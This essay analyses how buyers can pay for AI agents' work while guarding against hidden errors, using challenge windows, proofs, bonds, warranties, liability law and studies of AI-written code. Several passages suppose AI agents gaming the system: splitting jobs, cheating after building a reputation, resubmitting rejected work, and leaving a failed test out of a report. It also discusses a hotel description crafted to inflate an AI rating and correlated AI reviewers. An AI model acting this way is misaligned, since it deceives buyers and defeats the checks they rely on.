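The figures come from one system, whose unusually attentive owner set aside half an hour a week just to read its output. Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed, so the study can't show how many errors the tests caught. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the failures without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The figures leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, and since the system had been running only since early March, none could have lasted much more than three months. The 70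 percent is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general. But the study does show that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have failures that last longer than any of the marketplaces' windows.

### When two proofs replace most of the wait

Evidence that arrives before settlement can shorten the window by lowering p. Suppose a separate check would catch 60 percent of the billing module's serious errors. If the module passes, the chance of an error falls from 5 to 2.1 percent, and the best window for quick errors shrinks from 16 days to about seven. Passing a check that would catch 90 percent lowers the chance to 0.5 percent, and then no window is worth its cost. The company could pay up to $422 for such a check and still do better than with the best window alone.

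This assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the earlier ones. But a check tends to catch the easy ones, so the rest will surface more slowly and are better handled by a warranty or other recourse.

Base applied this idea in an upgrade called Azul, which went live on 26 May 2026. According to Base, the old system had a weakness beyond its seven-day wait. Someone had to challenge every false claim, so if challengers ran out of money for disputes, a false claim could become final. Since Azul, every claim needs a proof from the start, and there are two kinds:

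- A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of an Amazon server, recomputes the transactions and signs the result with a key that never leaves it.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed the rules, and Ethereum can check it without repeating the computation.

A claim with both an enclave's proof and a zero-knowledge proof waits one day. A claim with only one of them waits five days, reduced from seven by a later upgrade called Beryl. Base normally produces only the enclave's proof, so the one-day wait applies only if someone also pays for a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use a zero-knowledge proof to overturn a false claim that an enclave has signed.

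The second proof adds less if the two systems tend to accept the same false claims. If each system accepts one false claim in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both accept the same false claim one time in a million. If one in ten of the failures affects both systems, this happens one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

The two systems use different technology, but both must apply the same rules for Base's transactions, so a mistake in those rules could make them agree on a wrong result. Some of the same people also manage both systems. L2BEAT reports that a group of six signers at Coinbase, the company behind Base, controls the list of approved enclaves, and any three of them can change it without the security council. Together, the group and the council can replace the contract that checks both kinds of proof, without giving users time to withdraw first.

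### Emergency pauses and limits on early payment

A short window is less risky if someone can lengthen it when trouble appears. Buterin's plan for one- or two-day waits would let any member of a rollup's security council extend them. On Base, three signatures from a group of 12 are already enough to pause withdrawals.

Making a pause easy to trigger also makes it easy to abuse. A pause on Base can last three months unless Coinbase's signers and the security council jointly lift it. To limit abuse, Base lets the smaller group pause only once before the signers and the council have to act.

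If the buyer of the billing module could extend the window alone, it might threaten to do so to get a discount. Delaying the $3,000 by three months would cost an operator $59 at 8 percent annual interest, but about $770 if its capital cost 2 percent a week. To discourage this, the contract could allow one extension of fixed length and make the buyer pay the operator's interest if no error turns up. That charge has to be small enough that a buyer who really suspects an error still uses the extension. An independent auditor could decide on extensions instead and would have less reason to haggle, but the operator could bribe the auditor to stay quiet.

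Another way to limit the risk is to release small sums early and hold large ones longer. Three Sigma, a blockchain research firm, proposed a challenge period that depends on the total value of a batch of transactions and on the reputation of whoever submits it. An agent could try to avoid the longer wait by splitting a large job into many small ones. Adding up the value of a batch prevents this within the batch, but not across several batches or identities. An agent could also build a reputation by doing many small jobs honestly and then cheat on a big one.

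Under Sharma's draft, the seller can't receive more than the value of its bond before a verifier approves the work. The operator of the billing module could get at most $1,000 of its $2,000 fee early. If the operator has several jobs open, the limit should cover them all together, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule for bonds does. A limit on payment also does little to limit damage, since even a $50 job can leak a customer database.

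### Payment on a stated level of assurance

Sharma makes payment depend mainly on the chance of catching a seller who cheats, rather than on elapsed time. Let v be the chance that someone detects the cheating, proves it and gets a ruling before the deadline. For work under a challenge window, v is at most qF(T). Let P be the price, B the seller's bond and E the part of the price paid before the verdict.

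By doing no work at all, a seller saves at most P. If caught, it loses its bond and the unpaid part of the price. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if v(P − E + B) is at least P, which means that

B ≥ P(1 − v)/v + E.

In Sharma's example, an agent charges $180, deposits an $18 bond and faces a one-hour window. The bond deters cheating only if v is above 91 percent. For the billing module, with a price of $2,000 and a bond of $1,000, v must be at least 67 percent. If q is 25 percent and 80 percent of errors are found within the window, v is 20 percent and the bond would have to be $8,000. Keeping the $1,000 bond but paying $500 early would raise the required v from 67 to 80 percent.

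Sharma doesn't rely on open challenge alone, because nobody is obliged to check the work. By default, an independent verifier runs a set of tests on every delivery, and the seller gets paid if the work passes. Both sides agree on the tests before signing, so the buyer can't swap in harder ones later. The bond stays locked until a challenge window has also closed, so some waiting remains.

The draft treats v as 100 percent when a verifier tests every delivery, which is true only for faults that the tests can detect. If no test covers a subscriber who changes plan just before renewal, v for the double charge is zero, and the verifier's approval makes the module look safer than it is. The formula also concerns sellers who cheat deliberately, so it doesn't help much when an honest operator doesn't know about the fault.

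Testing everything is affordable only when tests are cheap. Sharma estimates that if a check costs more than about a tenth of the work's price, no bond a seller would sensibly post can make it worthwhile for outsiders to challenge the work. For the billing module that limit is $200, which buys less than a day of a skilled engineer's time. As of September 2026, Sharma knew of nobody using the protocol to settle contracts.

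### Payment on proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and replaces the challenge window with a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a computer can check line by line. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate.

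The agent works inside a controlled program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. Before every action, the agent must prove that the action will keep to the contract, whatever happens next within an agreed model of the world. If it tries to book a partner hotel rated 5, or to send the passport to an address in a fraudulent email, it can't produce a valid proof and the Airlock does nothing. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

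The system handles judgements such as the hotel rating by having both sides choose an AI model and a prompt before signing. The model's rating of each hotel then counts as true, and the agent can't keep asking for a better one. But a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating, and a proof would then rely on a bad rating.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can also specify the wrong thing. One that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip, even with a valid proof at every step. They suggest using AI assistants to search for such gaps before anyone signs, but haven't tested this. An agent may also fail to find a proof in time, even when one exists.

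For tasks with clear rules, proofs have a large advantage over tests. Suppose the operator had to prove, before collecting its fee, that the billing module never charges a subscriber twice for the same period. Whoever wrote that rule would only need to realise that double charges are bad. The proof would still have to cover subscribers who change plan just before renewal, a case that tests would miss unless someone thought of it.

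| Task | What a machine can check exactly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a data file | Every row of the original appears once, in the agreed format | Whether the original data were right |
| Billing module | No subscriber pays twice for the same period | Whether the price list and tax rates are right |
| Three-night trip | Bookings for every night, within the budget | Whether the family likes the hotel, or the hotel cancels later |
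| Market research report | Every quotation appears in its source | Whether the conclusions follow |

Even the file conversion needs a rule that no rows may be missing, as well as an accuracy target. Sharma points out that a target of 99 percent accuracy, measured only on the rows returned, would let an agent pass by delivering one correct row out of millions.

So when a machine can check everything the buyer cares about, the parties can settle as soon as the proof passes. For most jobs, it can check only part. The parties could then release part of the fee when the proof passes and hold the rest for a window in which to check what the proof doesn't cover. For the billing module, that would mostly be the price list and tax rates, which an accountant could compare with the official figures in a few hours.

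### Checkers that miss the same errors

Having a different AI model review the work may be a cheap way to raise q, but a second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. Suppose two AI reviewers each find 80 percent of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4 percent of errors escape both, and approval by both lowers the chance of an error in the billing module from 5 to 0.2 percent. If half of the errors that one misses also escape the other, 10 percent escape both and the chance is 0.5 percent. If both always miss the same errors, the chance is 1.0 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

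Two reviewers are likely to miss the same errors if they run on the same model, and they may do so if their models learned from similar text. The agent that wrote the code may miss those errors too. It has probably fixed the errors it could find, so most of those left are ones that a reviewer built on the same model can't find either.

Wu tried an AI reviewer that criticised the assistant's output every day. It found real faults, including an invented story, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it report that a message had been cut short when it hadn't. Wu concludes that such a reviewer is part of the system it reviews, has the same weaknesses, and needs the same tests.

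Checking who owns a reviewer isn't enough. Sharma's draft compares the identities of the buyer, seller and verifier, and doesn't let a verifier declare itself independent. Software that follows Pinto's more cautious draft reports who chose the body that hears disputes, but never labels that body independent. These rules make it harder for a seller to approve its own work, but they don't show whether two unrelated firms use the same AI model.

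The buyer can plant errors to measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each misses 4 out of 20, they should have about one miss in common by chance. If they share three or four, the buyer should replace one of them. A reviewer that works in a different way is more useful than another model reading the same code. For instance, the billing company could compare what every subscriber paid with the price list each month. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the code, and it would flag the first double charge within weeks, even if the customer never complained.

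## Remedies that remain after the window closes

A buyer can pay early and still hold the seller responsible for errors that surface later. Most trade works this way. A builder, for example, collects payment when the owner moves in but may have to pay for hidden faults years later.

The company that ordered the billing module could pay the $2,000 fee on delivery and keep only the operator's $1,000 bond locked for a year. An operator that delivers ten such modules a month would then have $120,000 tied up instead of $360,000, and its yearly interest would fall from $28,800 to $9,600.

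After the window closes, the buyer no longer holds most of the money, so it has to find the operator, prove the error and make the operator pay. Recourse also only compensates for a loss, whereas keeping the module switched off during the window can prevent one.

### Visible and latent defects

The law treats latent defects, which a buyer could not have seen at delivery, differently from those the buyer could have seen. Under *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), a clause in the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government can inspect supplies and reject faulty ones. Once it accepts them, the acceptance is "conclusive" except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, unless the contract provides otherwise. If a latent defect appears, the government can make the contractor repair or replace the supplies at no extra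 cost, or demand back a fair part of the price.

The clause sets no final date for latent defects. A challenge window treats silence as approval, but under the clause a contractor stays responsible even if the government never inspects. A contractor that resubmits rejected supplies must also disclose the rejection. AI marketplaces could copy this disclosure rule, because without it an agent can keep resubmitting a module until a tired reviewer accepts it.

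The rewritten Part 46 of the FAR defines a patent (visible) defect as any defect that exists at acceptance and isn't latent, so whether a defect is patent depends largely on how hard the buyer should have looked. The law firm Cohen Seglias describes a 1973 case in which an appeals board ruled that a defect was patent because the government could have found it "without undue effort". A defect that the government already knew about can't be latent, however hard it was to find.

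Cheap bug finders are shifting the line between visible and latent errors in AI-written code. If a $50 scan would have revealed the renewal fault, a court might call the fault visible even though no human reviewer would have noticed it. Buyers that don't use such tools could lose protection as the tools improve. The parties can avoid this dispute by listing in the contract the checks the buyer must run and agreeing that any error those checks miss counts as latent.

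### Clocks that start at discovery

The Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in nearly every US state. The New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014), New York's version of the code's section 2-607, says that a buyer can't reject goods it has accepted but may keep other remedies. The buyer loses every remedy if it doesn't notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it. The buyer also has to prove the breach.

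Section 2-608, the New York State Senate's *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part*, lets the buyer undo the acceptance. The defect must substantially reduce the goods' value to the buyer, and the buyer must have missed it because it was hard to find or because the seller gave assurances. This right ends once the goods have changed substantially for reasons other than their own defects. If the billing company has rewritten half of the module by February, it may be too late to return the module, but the company could still claim damages.

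A separate section of the UCC generally bars lawsuits more than four years after delivery, even if the buyer didn't know about the defect. US courts have often applied the UCC to packaged software, but they may treat a contract to write custom code as a service and apply other rules.

The CISG, a United Nations treaty on sales between businesses in different countries, has a shorter limit. According to CISG-online's *Art. 39 CISG*, the buyer must describe the defect to the seller within a reasonable time of discovering it, and in any case within two years of receiving the goods, unless the contract contains a guarantee with a different period. The two-year limit applies only to this notice. National law sets the deadline for suing, and *A Time-Limit Running Wild?* examines how the two deadlines can conflict.

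The UN commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2004) collected court decisions on this article, including some in which buyers lost because they had told the wrong person. In one case, an employee with no authority to receive complaints promised to pass one on but didn't, and the court ruled that the buyer had given no valid notice. A complaint to an AI support agent could fail in the same way, so a contract for AI work should name an address for notices.

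Businesses can also agree on a shorter period. UNCITRAL reports that courts have generally enforced such agreements, although one refused to apply an eight-day limit because the clause was illegible and the seller had added it after the sale. A marketplace's terms could therefore take away most of the protection that sales law gives a business buyer by default. The company should read the terms on latent errors before relying on the UCC or the CISG.

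### Long-stops

If the time limit for suing starts when the damage happens, it can expire before the buyer knows there is a claim. In Pirelli v Oscar Faber, a 1983 English case, a factory chimney had cracked by 1970, the owner noticed in 1977, and the House of Lords ruled that it was too late to sue the engineers. Starting the limit only at discovery would avoid this but could leave a seller liable indefinitely.

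The Latent Damage Act 1986 covers negligence claims in England and Wales other than those for personal injury. Section 1 gives claimants six years from when the claim arises, or three years from the day they knew, or could reasonably have found out, about the damage, its cause and who was responsible, whichever ends later. A long-stop bars all claims 15 years after the negligent act, even if nobody has noticed the damage by then.

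Section 2 of the *Latent Damage Act 1986* lifts the long-stop if the defendant deliberately concealed the facts. FAR's fraud exception has a similar effect, as does a CISG article that restores the buyer's remedies when the seller knew of the defect and did not disclose it. It is less clear how these exceptions apply to AI agents. Suppose the billing agent's log shows a failed renewal test that the agent left out of its report, and nobody at the operator read the log. The operator could argue that it had concealed nothing. A contract can settle this by treating whatever the agent recorded as known to its operator.

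### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It replaces rules from 1985 and counts software and AI systems as products, including those people use over the internet.

The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Member states still have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many seemed unlikely to be ready. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. If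 a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't use the directive against a company until it becomes part of national law.

The directive won't help anyone with the billing module's double charges. It compensates people but not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
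- loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work.

Pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any of these kinds of damage, doesn't count, and neither do breaches of privacy. If the module deleted a subscriber's family photos, the subscriber could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its agent.

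An agent's operator may also escape liability when it delivers source code, because the directive treats source code itself as information rather than a product. The company that runs the code might be liable instead, since "manufacturer" includes anyone who has a product made under their own name or makes one for their own use.

Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The defence must also hold for as long as they control the product, for instance by supplying updates. If a new AI model could have found a flaw in 2028, a manufacturer still updating the software then would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it. Reed Smith reports that Finland doesn't allow this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

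An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue ends in any case ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to show. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if it results from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. An AI product that keeps changing substantially might therefore never reach the end of that period.

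The table estimates how many errors would surface before each legal limit. It uses the two-group curve for Linux kernel bugs and the seven-year average lifetime of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL.

| Rule | Final limit | Kernel bugs found by then | OpenSSL vulnerabilities found by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISG | Notice within 2 years of handover | 72% | 25% |
| UCC | Lawsuit within 4 years of delivery | 83% | 44% |
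| EU directive | Lawsuit within 10 years of going on the market | 96% | 76% |
| Latent Damage Act | Lawsuit within 15 years of the negligent act | 99% | 88% |

The true shares are probably lower, because the kernel data leave out bugs not yet found. Still, even the CISG's two-year limit is far longer than any marketplace's challenge window. Extending a limit from ten years to 15 adds little for ordinary bugs but helps with security flaws in a product like OpenSSL.

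The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Socialists, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. For now, a business that loses money through an AI agent's hidden error has to rely on its contract and on national law.

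### Why sellers offer warranties

Economists have explained warranties as insurance, as a signal of quality and as an incentive to take care.

In 1977 Geoffrey Heal described guarantees as a way to share risk. A small company may struggle with a $20,000 loss, but a large operator can include such losses in its price. If it delivers 120 modules a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious error, it can expect about six losses a year. This pricing works only if the errors are independent. If the same AI model wrote all 120 modules and made the same mistake in each, the operator would face claims of $2.4 million at once.

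Michael Spence in 1977 and Sanford Grossman in 1981 showed how a warranty can reveal quality. Suppose 1 percent of a good operator's modules contain a serious error, compared with 10 percent of a bad one's. A promise to pay $20,000 for each error would cost the good operator an average of $200 per module and the bad one $2,000. If buyers pay an extra $1,000 per module for the promise, only the good operator gains by making it. Grossman added that buyers will then assume that sellers without a warranty offer the lowest quality.

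A warranty is a weaker signal of an operator's quality when errors surface late. Only 31 percent of slow errors surface within a year, so a one-year warranty against them costs the good operator $61 per module and the bad one $612, and both would offer it for $1,000. An operator that plans to close before the claims arrive can offer any warranty, since it won't have to pay them.

The third explanation is that a seller who has to pay for failures will try to prevent them. Joshua Wiener found in 1985 that American cars and appliances with better warranties were more reliable. This finding fits both the incentive and signal explanations, so it can't show which matters more. AI agents may also behave differently from carmakers.

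Buyers can be careless too. George Priest argued in 1981 that warranties leave buyers with the losses they can prevent or insure against more cheaply than sellers can, which would explain why many warranties exclude misuse. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross showed in 1985 that when both sides affect the risk of failure, a warranty that covers the whole loss makes the buyer careless, while a partial one weakens the seller's incentive to prevent failure.

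Suppose the billing company's monthly comparison of charges with its price list costs $600 a year and cuts the loss from an error from $20,000 to $5,000. If the chance of an error is 5 percent a year, the comparison saves an average of $750 a year, so it is worth doing. But if a warranty pays more than 20 percent of the loss, the company's share of the saving is less than $600, and it won't make the comparison.

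Suppose the operator can spend $200 on extra tests that lower the chance of an error from 15 to 5 percent. If the company makes its monthly comparison, the tests save $500 on average. The operator will run them only if it has to pay at least 40 percent of the loss, so no simple split of the loss makes both sides careful. A better contract would cover the whole loss, but only if the company makes and records the monthly comparison.

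### The smallest bond that deters

A bond can deter carelessness even when it is too small to cover the loss. Suppose an operator can save g by skimping on a job, for example by leaving out an expensive test. The buyer has already paid the fee, so the operator risks only its bond, B. Let W be the liability period, the time after delivery during which the operator loses the bond if someone proves an error. As before, q is the chance that a competent challenger looks, and F(W) is the share of errors that such a challenger finds within that period.

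If skimping always leaves an error, the operator expects to lose qF(W)B by it. Skimping doesn't pay if that is at least g, so the bond must be at least

g/(qF(W)).

If the operator saves $500 and has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the bond must be at least $2,000. Sharma's formula gives the same answer for a seller who is paid in full in advance and saves the whole price by doing no work.

A 25 percent risk is realistic for slow errors. If people find 0.1 percent of the remaining errors a day and q is 80 percent, the risk reaches 25 percent in about a year. The next table keeps those assumptions and changes only the liability period. The cost of tying up the bond is simple interest at 8 percent a year.

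| Liability period | Chance of catching the operator | Smallest bond | Interest over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.4% | $21,100 | $139 |
| 1 year | 24% | $2,040 | $164 |
| 3 years | 53% | $940 | $225 |
| 10 years | 78% | $640 | $513 |

A longer liability period allows a smaller bond, but total interest rises because each additional year reveals fewer errors than the one before, so an operator with plenty of capital would prefer a large bond for a short time. Few small operators could deposit $21,100 for a $2,000 job, so they need a longer period. For the renewal fault, no bond deters skimping if the operator gets it back after six months.

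The formula also understates the cost of deterrence, because skimping usually raises the chance of an error without making one certain. If it raises the chance from 5 to 25 percent, the bond has to be five times as large, or $10,000 in the example. Even a careful operator would lose that bond in 1.25 percent of cases and would add about $125 to its price to cover the risk.

Operators also care less about money they might lose years from now. If a locked bond earns the operator nothing and the operator discounts future money by 8 percent a year, the ten-year bond has to be about $1,390 instead of $640. Banks face the same problem when they claw back bonuses long after paying them.

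A bond is a poor way to compensate the buyer. Locking up $1,000 costs 22 cents a day. If errors surface slowly and there is a 5 percent chance that one exists, the buyer's expected compensation is at most 5 cents a day. The bond is worth its cost only if it makes the operator more careful. The company needs someone who can cover a $20,000 loss without setting aside $20,000 for every module.

### When the seller can't pay

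The billing agent isn't a legal person, so the company has to claim against the operator behind it. If the operator owns only a laptop and a $1,000 bond, a court judgment for $20,000 is worth little more than the bond. The threat of a judgment also does little to deter the operator, who loses the same amount whether the damage is $1,000 or $1 million.

According to *Time limits for negligence actions in respect of latent damage*, the three-year period starts when the claimant knows enough that it would be justified to sue a defendant who admitted liability and could pay. The period therefore runs even if the actual defendant has no money. The EU directive allows governments to set up funds for injured people when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, but it doesn't require them to.

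A seller that is solvent at delivery may also close before an error surfaces. If a fraction c of the remaining operators closes each day and people find a fraction b of the remaining errors, the share of errors that surface while the operator is still in business is

b/(b + c).

Suppose 20 percent of operators close each year, or about 0.06 percent a day. If errors are found at a rate of 10 percent a day, over 99 percent would surface before the operator closes. At 0.1 percent a day, 62 percent would, and the other 38 percent would surface afterward. Unlike a warranty that only the operator backs, a bond that a third party holds can outlast the operator.

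Insurance addresses both problems, as long as the policy covers late claims. If errors surface slowly, insuring the billing module's first-year losses above a $2,000 bond would cost about $275 in expected claims, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The operator would still pay the first $2,000 of any loss from its own bond, so it would have a reason to take care.

Professional liability policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. An operator that closes in June and cancels its policy leaves the company uninsured when the double charges appear in February. The contract should therefore require the operator to buy run-off cover, which continues after the business closes, and to pay for it in advance. French construction law goes further by requiring builders to insure their liability for serious defects for ten years. The owner also takes out a separate policy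 that pays for repairs before anyone has established who was at fault.

An insurer still faces the risk of many modules failing together, since several operators may use the same AI model. It can limit how many modules from one model it covers, or charge more for them, but it can't know the size of that risk until some of the slow errors have surfaced.

Another option is to make the deployer liable, meaning the company that puts the agent's work into use. The public can find the deployer more easily than the operator, and the deployer usually has more money. The European Parliament and Council take this approach for the harms their directive covers. An injured person can claim from a company that sold the product under its own name, and that company can then try to recover the money from the maker of the faulty part. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A company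 that expects to pay for an operator's mistakes has good reason to choose an operator with insurance.

There are exceptions. A manufacturer can agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software firm whose code it uses. This helps small firms compete, but it also removes the threat of such a claim against the people who wrote the code. An online marketplace is liable only if it appears to supply the product itself or control the supplier, and then fails to name a responsible company within a month.

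Reputation can work without a court. An operator that earns $400 on each of ten modules a month would lose $12,000 if half of its customers stayed away for six months. That is a stronger incentive than its $1,000 bond, provided that buyers hear about the fault. The incentive is weak for an operator about to close and for a new one with no reputation to lose. Both should have to post a larger bond than an established operator whose older work has had time to show its faults.

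### Lost evidence

A claim also depends on evidence that may disappear. A year after delivery, the operator may have deleted the agent's logs, and the AI provider may have retired the model that wrote the module. The billing company may also have edited the code since then, which would let the operator argue that the company introduced the fault.

For code, the best evidence is usually the code itself. If the company keeps an exact copy of what the operator delivered, the contract, and a dated record of every later change, it can test the original code and show that it charges subscribers twice, without needing the agent's reasoning. The company would need the agent's logs to prove that the operator skimped on the work or knew of the fault, or to reconstruct a task that left no lasting product, such as a series of changes to a customer database.

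The FAR clause requires contractors to keep complete inspection records for as long as the contract specifies. A contract for AI work could likewise require the operator to keep the logs, instructions, test results and model version number until the liability period ends. The buyer or a third party should hold a copy in case the operator goes out of business.

Under the EU directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacked a legally required logging function. When an AI system is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the system works. The defendant can try to disprove each presumption.

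The billing company can't use these rules, because the directive doesn't cover its loss. But the parties could write the same presumption into their contract. If logs the operator had promised to keep were missing, the operator would then have to show that its work was sound.

### Harm that money can't undo

If an agent publishes patients' medical records, compensation can pay for legal help and perhaps for some of the distress, but nobody, not even a wealthy, fully insured operator, can make the records private again. The threat of a large claim may make an operator more careful, but that helps only with errors that more care would prevent.

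Such work needs safeguards before settlement. The buyer can keep real patient records away from the agent and require a person to approve anything before it leaves the system.

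## Accepting AI-written code

The discovery curves for software come mostly from code that people wrote. If errors in AI-written code surface on a different schedule, a buyer needs a different window. Several research teams have compared the two kinds of code in open-source projects, and their results conflict.

### How long AI-written lines last

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request. Once someone accepts it, the project merges it into the shared code. AI agents open pull requests too, and many leave a recognisable signature, so researchers can track when somebody changes or deletes the merged lines.

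Many of these studies report a hazard ratio, which is the daily chance that someone changes a still-intact AI-written line, divided by the same chance for a human-written line. A ratio of 1.5 means the AI-written line is 50 percent more likely to change on any given day, while a ratio below 1 means AI-written lines last longer.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. The hazard ratio for any change, comparing AI-written lines with human-written ones, was 1.11, but the data were compatible with values from 0.85 to 1.45, so they show no clear difference. For corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49, with a range of 1.05 to 2.12. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the AI-written lines and 2.7 percent of the human-written ones.

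In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compared 1,560 commits (saved sets of changes) from each of five agents with 1,560 from people. When they checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks, human commits were slightly more likely to have kept all their lines. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found a larger gap for whole functions and classes. Among those that developers removed, the median time to removal was three days for code added by agents and 34 days for code added by people.

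*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, January 2026) found the opposite. In 215 projects, AI-written lines lasted longer than human lines in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The difference was statistically significant when every pull request counted equally, however many lines it added, but not when every line counted equally.

In November the same researchers tested how far such choices affect the answer by analysing 854,139 lines of code in 88 different ways (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). They varied, for example, whether a line that only moves counts as changed, and whether to compare code within projects or across them. For agents that a developer supervises, mainly GitHub Copilot, the hazard ratio was below 1 in nearly all the analyses. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks alone, it could be above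 or below 1, depending on the analysis.

| How the researchers counted Devin's code | Hazard ratio, across projects |
|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 |
| Every pull request equally | 1.19 |
| Every block of neighbouring lines equally | 1.56 |
| Every line equally, but only code followed for at least eight months | 1.70 |

A single pull request contains 42 percent of Devin's lines, and developers changed few of them. It lowers the first figure, but the last figure excludes it. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. Only three did once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. None of the 22 comparisons within projects showed a difference, but only 31 projects had both Devin's code and human code, so these comparisons could have detected only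 a difference of roughly threefold or more.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective changes on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when they identified fixes with simple keyword rules and 1.37 when they used language models, and neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's sorting method agreed with human judgement much better than those keyword rules did, so their hazard ratio of 1.49 may well be right, but it needs confirmation.

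### Why a changed line is a poor sign of an error

After correcting for classification mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four code changes fixes a defect, whether AI or a person wrote the code. Nearly a fifth of the changes to the text of a line affected only blank space.

Early changes can also continue the original job. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original task or were the next in a series of similar ones. A buyer who counted them as discovered errors would think errors surface much faster than they do.

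Code can also contain an error even if none of its lines are ever changed. The billing module's code would stay the same until the double charge surfaced in February, and the repair might only add a missing check. A study that measures how long lines last would then count the faulty code as a success both before and after the repair.

### Counting fixes

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for later pull requests that repaired a file the original had changed, within 30 days of the original. Two people checked a sample, and a language model whose judgements were similar to theirs checked the rest. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 23 percent had a later fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5 percent had a fix for something the original had broken.

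The researchers compared agents with people over a shorter shared period, in which 3.7 percent of agent merges and 2.3 percent of human merges needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a range of 1.10 to 2.39.

More fixes could mean that AI-written code contains more errors, which would justify a longer window, or that people find errors sooner, which would justify a shorter one. If the billing module were 50 percent more likely to contain a serious error, its best window for quick errors would grow from 16 days to 20. If the chance stayed the same but people found errors 50 percent faster, the window would shrink to about 13 days.

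The timing of fixes suggests that agents' code has more errors rather than a different discovery rate. For both agents and people, half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week, which is what a constant discovery rate of about 9 percent a day would produce. A buyer can therefore keep the human discovery curve for the first month and raise p. The evidence after that is thin, because 30 days is too short to show slow errors, and even Xia and Miller's year of data is short compared with the lifetimes of kernel bugs. Most of the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared also date from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a lot since.

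Other attempts to count errors disagree:

- In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 26,283 merged pull requests, developers reversed Codex's changes within 90 days about half as often as human ones. They reversed Devin's about 1.3 times as often, and three other agents did not differ clearly from people.
- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company. AI-written pull requests more often had a bug fix from the same author within a week, but they also more often had a new feature. After allowing for these busier authors, no clear difference remained.
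- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. AI had written that commit only a third to a half as often as its share of all commits would predict.

The last result may partly reflect who does the fixing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made 70 percent of the verified fixes to it, and a count of human fixes leaves those out. Also, the commit before a fix may not be the one that caused the bug.

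Xia and Miller scanned each commit for security flaws with automated tools. AI-written code had 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. The warnings apply to the code as delivered, and some are false, so they don't show how long real flaws stay hidden.

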